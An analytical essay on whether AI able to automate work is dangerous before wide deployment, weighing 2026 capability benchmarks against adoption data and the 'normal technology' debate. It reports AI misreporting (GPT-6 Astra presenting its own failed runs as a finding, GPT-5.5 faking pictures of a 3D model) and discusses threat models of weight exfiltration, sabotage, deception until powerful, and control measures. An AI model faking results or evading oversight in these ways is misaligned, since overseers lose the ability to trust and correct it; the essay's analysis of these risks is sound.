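# Whether AI's ability to automate the economy is dangerous before it is deployed

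## What it means for AI to be able to automate work, and to be deployed

Artificial intelligence (AI) may become able to do most of the work people are now paid to do. Researchers who study its risks disagree about when that would become dangerous. On the deployment view, catastrophic danger arises only when AI is widely deployed, because until then people still do the work and control the systems involved. On the capability view, sufficiently capable AI is dangerous even without wide deployment, because a takeover, a coup or a war could come while most firms were still using AI for very little. Arguments between the two views often confuse what an AI system can do with what people are using it to do, so it helps to vary one while holding the other fixed.

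An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto computer chips and runs it. It could sit on a disk at the company that made it, or identical copies could run power plants, approve payments at banks and operate factories.

They therefore have the same capability. Capability means what an AI system can do when someone runs it and gives it the tools the task needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert review, distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers also add "scaffolding", code that lets a model plan, keep notes and operate a computer. A model may fail at a job without scaffolding but do it easily with some, so a fair test of capability includes scaffolding.

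Automation potential is the share of economic work AI could do if people used it wherever it was profitable. It depends on the model and on how many copies the available chips can run. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson says AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from rearranging their work around it, and could finish rearranging within a year if they made that a priority. AI can readily *automate* the task if there is also enough computing power to replace everyone who now does it. Davidson puts world output at about $100 trillion a year, half of it paid to labour, so AI that could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year. If the two worlds have the same chips and the same wages, the model's automation potential is the same in both.

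The two worlds differ in deployment, which means putting an AI system to real work. In the second world, deployment has gone very far through diffusion, the economists' term for the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and households.

The dispute is over whether the risk of catastrophe also differs. Catastrophe here means mass death, human extinction, or a lasting loss of humanity's control over its future. Mass unemployment does not count, and a coup or a war counts only if it leads to one of these outcomes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition of loss of control in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". It adds that in some irreversible cases people would survive but be marginalized.

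### Five stages between the disk and the economy

Between the two worlds lie intermediate cases, and most of the argument is about those. A model can be in any of five stages:

1. *Stored.* The weights exist and nobody runs them.
2. *Under test.* The developer or an outside evaluator runs the model to learn what it can do. Nobody relies on the results for real work, though a test may supply the same tools and network connection that a job would.
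3. *In internal use.* The developer's own staff put it to work, typically on software and AI research.
4. *Released to customers.* Outsiders use it through an app or a programming interface, or download the weights and run them on their own machines.
5. *Used across the economy.* Firms, public bodies and households have arranged their work around it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a developer's own use of a system as deployment, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". "Harmless until deployed" can therefore mean harmless until staff use the system, until customers can buy it, or until the economy depends on it. The deployment view needs only the last reading to be true, and an argument that refutes one reading may not refute the others.

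The stages overlap, since developers keep testing models they already sell and also use them in-house. A model at a later stage is not necessarily more capable. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them, and some never to be released. They reason that a leading company can extend its lead by using AI to do the work of AI researchers, its scarcest and most expensive staff, and can hide its progress from rivals by keeping the system in-house. If they are right, the world's most capable model at any given time may be one of the least widely deployed. It may also be among the least regulated because, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders.

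The gap between a model's release and its use across the economy can be long. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build much of their case on this gap and divide it into finer stages. Even a customer with full access may not get the best work a model can do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) give the example of DALL-E 2, an early image generator. They rated its ability "Expert" because it drew better than most people can, but thought it might be only "Competent" in ordinary use because most users could not write the instructions that brought out its best work.

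### Definitions by potential and definitions by effect

Writers on this subject call the level of AI that matters "transformative AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Whether a model that is stored but not deployed qualifies as either depends on which definition one uses.

Under the best-known definition of transformative AI, from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a model in storage can count as transformative while the world economy still grows at 3 per cent a year. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, quotes the definition as software that makes the economy's growth rate ten times faster, "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable". At 3 per cent growth the economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30 per cent it doubles in under three. Cotra gave the same condition in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021),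 an interview on the podcast AXRP, where she described forecasting the cost of training one model that would bring about the transition "if many copies of it were deployed everywhere".

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This too is most naturally read as a claim about ability, that the systems would outperform people if given the work. Morris and colleagues see a problem with tying AGI to economic value, because it seems to require deployment before anyone can observe the value. They propose the principle "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", under which a system counts as AGI once it is shown to do the required tasks at the required standard. A definition can then require that AI be able to replace a given share of workers, but not that it has already replaced them. They argue for this principle because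 law, custom or caution may keep a capable system out of use, and none of these is a fact about the system. Their scale therefore grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A "Competent AGI", for example, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Google's 2026 follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, still measures abilities.

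Other definitions depend on AI's observed economic impact. In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang define transformative AI this way, and would measure its impact by productivity growth. They distrust tests on a list of tasks chosen in advance, because useful work may include tasks nobody thought to list. This is a high standard, because trend growth in income per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 per cent a year.

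They also explain why great ability, fully used, might barely move the figures. In their example, an economy produces only think-pieces and buildings, and an AI makes writing a hundred times faster. They say the economy might only double. This could happen, for example, if half the workforce writes, half builds, and customers want the two products in fixed proportion. Nearly all the writers could then move to construction, which would roughly double the number of builders. Output would stop growing there because it is limited by the work AI does not speed up, in this case construction.

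The difference between ability and effect has mattered commercially. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows a contract term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to a December 2024 news report, the two companies had agreed that the test for AGI was whether OpenAI's systems had the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. METR's *AGI*, a briefing paper from an organisation that evaluates AI models, classes this as a definition by economic effect, alongside a proposal to wait for 10 per cent growth in the world economy. But the reported test was the *ability* to generate profit, so it is not clear that OpenAI had to earn any of it. In October 2025 the companies gave a panel of experts the job of verifying AGI, and in April 2026 the clause apparently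 ended. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published the day before, restates OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

The question of whether transformative AI could be dangerous before it transforms the economy needs a definition based on AI's potential, such as Cotra's. Under the definition in The Gradient, which is based on measured effects, the question hardly makes sense, because AI that has not yet changed the economy is not yet transformative. A definition based on measured effects does have the advantage of keeping people from mistaking good exam results for the ability to do useful work.

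### What each view has to claim

Taken literally, the capability view is false, because a model that nobody runs harms nobody, whatever it could do. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that merely storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable security threat. But the threat it describes is theft, and a thief has to run the model to do anything with it. METR's better point is that a company can end the risk from its own use of a model, by withdrawing the product or telling staff to stop using it, but can't rule out theft while the weights exist. The developer therefore doesn't have sole control over whether a stored model stays unused.

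A condition is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and *sufficient* if it is enough by itself. Running a model is necessary for it to do any damage, so any version of the capability view that could be true must require more than capability. The deployment view goes much further and claims that *wide* deployment is necessary for catastrophe. It does not claim that wide deployment is sufficient, so its holders can consistently believe that well-made AI could run every power plant on Earth in perfect safety. The capability view denies that wide deployment is necessary. It holds that capability plus something much smaller is sufficient for serious danger, meaning a substantial chance of catastrophe. Its defenders make three separate claims about what that smaller thing is.

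One claim is that limited use, even inside a single company, can be enough to make AI dangerous. METR lists ways this might happen. Employees could secretly misuse a model, or the model could pursue unintended aims, sabotage research and copy its own weights to outside machines. Kokotajlo imagines a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run and acts as the power behind a political faction. At that price it would replace almost no workers, but it might still push the world past the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.

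Another argument is that capability makes wide deployment hard to stop. This is compatible with the view that only widely deployed AI is dangerous. If being able to automate the economy reliably leads to automating it, the time to act is before the ability arrives. In January 2026 Cotra argued in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies and chip makers will race to automate themselves, and that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay them by a couple of years at most. Morris and colleagues see a weaker link: capability "unlocks" more autonomous uses but does not determine them, because designers and users still choose. Ramani and Wang give examples of people choosing not to automate. The London Underground still has drivers, although the technology to replace them, wholly or in part, has existed for decades.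 These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Cotra is writing about one lightly regulated, technology-minded industry, and Ramani and Wang about housing, health care and transport. AI could spread quickly through the first and make little progress in the others. Whether that would be dangerous depends on how much of the economy AI has to run before it is a threat.

The third claim is that other people's expectations of the capability are dangerous in themselves. Morris and colleagues note that the first country to build AI better than every human at everything might gain a large military advantage, which could destabilise international relations. A rival government that foresees such an advantage has a reason to act before it exists. On this claim, the danger requires neither deployment nor the capability itself, because a convincing bluff would give rivals the same reason to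 act.

The deployment view also has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form is that AI must run most of the economy before it can cause a catastrophe. One argument for it is that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs until it is self-sufficient, meaning that it has enough machinery to survive and multiply if every human died. Ramani and Wang reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, writing that scenarios of an uncontrollable AI "must clear the same difficult hurdles an economic transformation must". The weaker form is that AI must run only the critical parts, such as the power grid, the payment system and the armed forces. METR's briefing paper on AGI warns that AI in charge of major corporate, military or government functions would have power and resources it could use for sabotage, but it does not claim that AI must hold such a position to cause a catastrophe,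 as the weaker form does.

Different evidence would refute each of these two forms. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports the standard view that a general technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and gives rise to further inventions. This view makes spread necessary for economic change but leaves open whether catastrophe also requires it. A country could give AI control of its power grid and missiles while offices and building sites carried on as before. If that could lead to catastrophe, the stronger form is wrong, but the weaker one could still be right. If a few thousand AI copies working inside one developer could start a catastrophe without controlling any infrastructure, both forms are wrong.

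## How far the use of AI lags behind its ability in 2026

In late 2026, AI models could finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, while economic statistics showed little sign of anything unusual. The size of this gap matters to both views of the danger, but it is hard to measure. Researchers test models to measure ability, survey firms to measure use, and look for breaks in national statistics to measure economic effect, and all three methods have large errors.

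### Time horizons

The most quoted measure of ability is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced at METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t. The curve has the form

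p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Higher reliability shortens the horizon a good deal. If b were 1, for example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of under seven hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also does not have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

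*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, gives the latest figures. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Kwa and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of seven months. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the update needed much longer tasks.

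METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of how long they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress of early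 models look greater than it was, but casts little doubt on the recent doublings, which came on longer tasks.

Even an accurate time horizon would not show the share of jobs AI could do. METR's tasks come mainly from three technical fields, and a computer can score the answers. The human testers also start without background knowledge of the project, so they probably take longer than an employee who knows it. METR found that success drops substantially when people judge an agent's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

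The November update therefore included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at tasks that require judgment too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

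AI companies' records of their own work suggest how large the difference between tests and real work might be. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons on tasks inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons for equally capable models. At 80 per cent success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a general index of test scores. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's current pace. Naam also found that the difference was growing.

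### Tests of paid work

Other tests use work that people are paid to do. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes GDPval, for which OpenAI's economists chose 44 occupations that contribute heavily to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, which take a person seven hours on average. On 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than a human professional's 83 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported no GDPval score for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes report of October 2026.

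Scores are far lower on the Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It uses 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best score in October 2025 was 2.5 per cent. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects because American export controls interrupted the test, but it would still have scored 14.6 per cent if it had failed all the others.

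A model can score 83 per cent on GDPval and a rival only 16 per cent on the Remote Labor Index partly because the projects differ. GDPval covers common professional tasks. Each Remote Labor Index project is a whole commission, often in a visual medium, and the client receives finished files in any of 72 formats. For *GDPx*, the industry analysts Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose even harder work from fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and materials science, and the best model scored 12 per cent. These percentages depend on which tasks the test makers picked, so they do not measure the share of the economy that AI could automate. Kan and colleagues, for example, deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

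The Remote Labor Index also allows a rough calculation of which work would be worth automating. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a freelancer only if the AI fails. Let w be the freelancer's price, c the cost of running the AI, r the cost of checking its work and p its chance of success. The client pays c + r + (1 − p)w on average, compared with w without AI, so trying AI saves money only if c + r is less than p × w.

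The 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000, or about $600 each. The expected value of an attempt, p × w, is therefore about $97 for Fable 5, which the testers allowed to spend up to $150 per project. For Opus 4.8 it is $50, the same as its spending limit. If the models spent their full budgets, a client who gave every project to AI first would lose money after paying for checking, though the models may have spent less. A client who could tell in advance which projects Fable 5 would complete would pay at most $150 plus the cost of checking for about $600 of work. At these prices, the share worth automating is between zero and 16 per cent, depending on how well clients can predict success.

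### One workplace as an example

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that employees of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Staff marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Yet if an employee had submitted any of the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the standard for employees either.

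The one exception was making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test. The task was worth automating, and Epoch, the workers' employer, now partly automates it. Hong and colleagues give no costs and don't say how much of the working week charts take up, so these results don't show what share of the job AI could do or already does.

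The cost of checking helps to explain why charts were automated first. In an invented example, an employee would take an hour to make a chart, at a cost of $60, while a model would make it for $1 and a colleague would spend $5 worth of time checking it. AI is then worth trying if it succeeds more than one time in ten. Research costs much more to check. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a discovery about the models. A colleague would have to go through the experiment to catch a mistake like that, and this might take almost as long as running it.

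At Epoch, the use of AI lags only slightly behind its ability. The main limit on automation there is that the models aren't good enough. Few employers are as familiar with AI or as keen to try it, so Epoch's lag is close to the smallest one could expect.

### Use and effect across the economy

Across the economy the lag looks much larger. In May 2026, Shenk reported in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* that AI implementation was below 10 per cent in most sectors, according to US Census Bureau data. Tawil cites a much higher figure for exposure, the share of work that AI could affect: researchers at OpenAI, Wharton and the Centre for the Governance of AI estimated that GPT-4, with the software people were likely to build around it, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46 per cent of workers. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models.

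The difference between the two numbers does not measure unused automation potential. The exposure study measures whether AI could make a task faster, which is easier than doing it without a person, and leaves out whether using AI would be profitable. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate Shenk reports, thinks AI will affect only about 5 per cent of output, because most valuable work has no clear measure of success. If Acemoglu is right, there is hardly any gap between AI's use and its ability. The Census figure is also limited, since a firm can count as a user whether one person drafts letters with a chatbot or AI runs its whole accounts department.

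Use is also very uneven. Top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say they have almost entirely automated their coding, according to Tawil. AI may already be affecting hiring. Stanford researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other workers, though economists dispute how much of this is due to AI.

For the economy as a whole, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents the Takeoff Tracker, a set of 12 indicators that should rise if AI starts to cause explosive growth. In June 2026 the Lab classed seven indicators as neutral, three as mild evidence and two as strong evidence, and found "no decisive evidence of takeoff". The neutral indicators included growth in output, growth in output per hour worked, and long-term interest rates. The three classed as mild evidence were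 electricity generation, computing equipment's share of business equipment, and the growing weight of software relative to research and development.

The two strong results, for the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of software and R&D in businesses' fixed assets, are weaker than they sound. The Lab fits a trend to each indicator's history up to 2019, then simulates how far the indicator could have drifted by chance if the trend had gone flat in 2010. It counts a recent value as mild evidence if it is at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations, and as strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th. An indicator that was rising long before ChatGPT and kept rising can therefore count as strong evidence, and by the Lab's description, both of these did so. Five of the 12 indicators reached the 80th percentile, but one would expect two or three to reach it by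 chance even if nothing had changed since 2010.

### Errors in both directions

Some of the gap between test scores and use comes from the tests. Work that a computer can mark is the easiest to train and test models on, so published scores come disproportionately from what AI does best. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor, a company that also makes such tests, found that 29 AI benchmarks cover only 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a standard list of American jobs. They reach 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 in the group that includes doctors and nurses. Using AI as the judge inflates scores further. 新智元 reports that AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold on the Remote Labor Index. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

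Unrecorded use also makes the gap look too large. A survey of managers may miss an employee who pays for a chatbot privately and tells nobody. Some of the benefit could also be missing from the statistics. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six signs of an approaching takeoff, including productivity growth that standard accounts fail to capture. Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves that sign out of the tracker for now because it is so hard to measure.

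Other errors make the gap look too small because they hide ability. A poor set-up can lower a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software adapted to the model. Most public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, before Anthropic deployed it, and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. These observations became public on 9 November. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about a third in those seven weeks, and developers may wait longer to release other models.

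### The gap and the danger

AI was far from running most of the economy in 2026, so if catastrophe requires that, as the stronger form of the deployment view holds, it was not imminent. The low figures for use are much less relevant to the weaker form, which concerns only critical systems, because a sector that uses very little AI can still use it to control those systems.

A year in which AI was capable but little used does not test the view that AI's ability to automate the economy is dangerous before it is deployed. That view concerns AI good enough to do most work, and the best model on the Remote Labor Index still failed more than four projects in five. No AI could yet automate the economy, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2026 can't show that such AI would be safe before it is deployed.

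Averages over many occupations are also a poor guide to what a hostile AI, or a small group of plotters using AI, could do. They might need to break into computer networks or speed up AI research, but they would not need to animate a cartoon or produce an architect's drawings. The skills they might need are in the technical fields where METR finds the longest time horizons. AI could therefore become dangerous in these fields while its average score on freelance work remained low.

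Economic statistics might give no warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker uses direct measures of economic impact rather than more speculative leading indicators, and it compares one-year averages. If AI began to transform the economy, the tracker could take months to show it. Over the year covered by one average, METR's time horizons would double three times.

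## The argument that risk comes from deployment

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor have made the fullest case that AI's dangers depend on how people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that people should think of AI as they do electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and stayed under human control. They restated the thesis that September in a guide for their newsletter of the same name, writing that benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

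That sentence is less reassuring than it seems, because of what "deployed" means here. The guide states that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once by putting it into a chatbot they already use. Diffusion takes decades, because people have to learn what the model is good for and rearrange their work around it. If risk arrives with deployment in this sense, it could arrive on the day of release. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need further premises to show that people will have the time and the means to deal with it.

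### Capability and power

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes capability from power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools allow them to change the planet's climate. An AI system's power likewise depends on things outside the model, such as the tools it can operate, the permissions people give it and the institutions that act on its output. Suppose a bank runs two copies of one model. One drafts payments for an employee to approve, and the other can send any sum anywhere. Although the copies are equally capable, only the second has the power to empty the bank.

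A figure in the 2025 essay shows two views of one causal chain, in which AI becomes more capable, gains power as a result, and escapes people's control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, which leaves two links where people could break the chain. Those who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human, doubt that anyone can keep such a system from gaining power. They therefore work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, so that even a powerful system would do no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment will be reliable enough to depend on, so they want to stop AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

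The risk from this chain can be written as a × m, where a is the chance that a highly capable AI system gains enough power to cause a catastrophe, and m is the chance that a system with that much power would cause one. Alignment research tries to reduce m, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to reduce a. Halving either number halves the risk, so the formula alone is no reason to prefer one approach. The two sides disagree about which number people can change, and whether a can stay low as capability rises.

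The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that nobody can define intelligence well enough to rank different species on one scale. The AI Futures Project answers that size is just as hard to define, yet a jumbo jet is clearly bigger than a person, and Mozart was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew. This is a fair answer about the word "intelligence", but it barely addresses the distinction between capability and power, since Mozart's intelligence would not have freed him from a locked cell.

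Another of the group's arguments is a stronger objection. The group expects AI companies to use superintelligence to get past obstacles, for example by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". If an AI can talk an official into giving it a permission, or break the software that enforces one, then its permissions rise with its capability and are much harder to limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. This reply is convincing for limits such as the time it takes to build a factory, but less convincing for limits such as passwords.

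### Speed limits between a method and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages in the path from a new AI method to its effects on society. Narayanan summarised them in slides for a World Bank conference, using software as the example.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
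| Products | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps professionals | Unreliable abilities; the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning time; safety |
| Adaptation | Software made for each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms |

Products lag behind methods because an ability that works most of the time may still be useless. Their newsletter gives the example of a food-delivery app that works only 80 per cent of the time. Some products also have to learn from real use, which can be slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development because a car that learns by making mistakes on real roads can kill people.

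In a 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan presented new measurements of reliability. Over about two years, the accuracy of models from three leading companies rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an AI agent always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of its tasks, a firm can hand those tasks over to it, but if it may fail at any task 30 per cent of the time, the firm can't safely hand over anything. Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished these two cases.

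Early adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant somebody already suspected an infection.

Adaptation is the slowest stage. Factory owners gained little when they simply replaced a steam engine with electric power. The large gains took about 40 years to arrive, after owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

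People can slow down or redirect any of these stages. Automated trading may have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. New rules then required circuit breakers that halt trading. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, a more cautious rival. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry less about how fast capability grows, since it has no effect until it has passed through these stages.

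The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be wary of official prediction tools, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that surveys like this mix risky uses with harmless ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. The gap between the 76 and 12 per cent figures suggests that the surveys asked different questions, and neither figure shows how much the doctors relied on the answers.

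The AI Futures Project is concerned mainly with adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Hardly any of the usual reasons for slow diffusion apply inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. Their argument therefore does not cover one of the places where a small amount of deployment could do the most harm.

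Inside AI companies, the main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. The AI Futures Project expected this to begin within two to ten years and called it the biggest disagreement between the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor gave it little space in the essay because, according to their guide, they think the obstacles to building and deploying very powerful AI lie mostly outside the laboratory. In his keynote, Narayanan said that even if AI designed a cure for cancer, the clinical trials would often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

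The example shows why benefits could be slow, but it gives much less reason to expect harm to be slow. A new drug needs regulators' approval and patients' consent, and an attack needs neither. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for human attackers, writing in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". An AI system acting on its own aims would not need to either.

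Narayanan told the conference that the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future impacts very different from past ones. According to a footnote in the guide, the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieve self-improvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* that AI cannot be treated as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects (Clark, 2026). Narayanan and Clark could both be right about what would follow from such an advance, but they differ on how likely it is.

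### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies less on slow diffusion than some critics assume. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that they jump from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is normal, although impacts may be gradual only at first. That would be a serious flaw if their case for safety depended on gradual impacts, but according to the guide, it doesn't.

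The guide separates economic arguments from safety arguments. The economic argument is that more capable models will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan and Kapoor say the two overlap so little that a reader can accept one and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson has done roughly that, agreeing that AI's effects on jobs would be slow but expecting it to become dangerous quickly in areas such as hacking and biology.

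The low rates of AI use in 2026 support the economic argument, but they are not evidence that people could control a hostile AI, because the rates would be the same if people could not.

Control, in this sense, means preventing an AI system from doing serious damage even if its aims are bad. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Auditors can test a system before and during use, monitoring software can alert a person when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers can stop the system automatically. Under the security rule of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its job requires. Simple, reliable AI systems can also supervise more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reject two extremes, trusting the system's own judgment and having a person approve every action. They think that with the second, either the person ends up approving actions without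 properly checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about alignment start with misuse. A criminal who wants to steal passwords might ask a model to write a persuasive email. The email is harmful only because of what the criminal plans to do with it, and the model has no information about that plan, so it cannot distinguish fraud from marketing. They would therefore put the main defences in email filters, browsers and operating systems. They expect these defences to work against misaligned AI as well.

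Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to discover bad aims before giving a system much power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before letting it run a factory. But a system that behaved well until it had enough power to stop pretending would pass every trial and be given more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to look for signs of deceit. They may be right, but then giving systems power gradually protects people only if these detection methods work.

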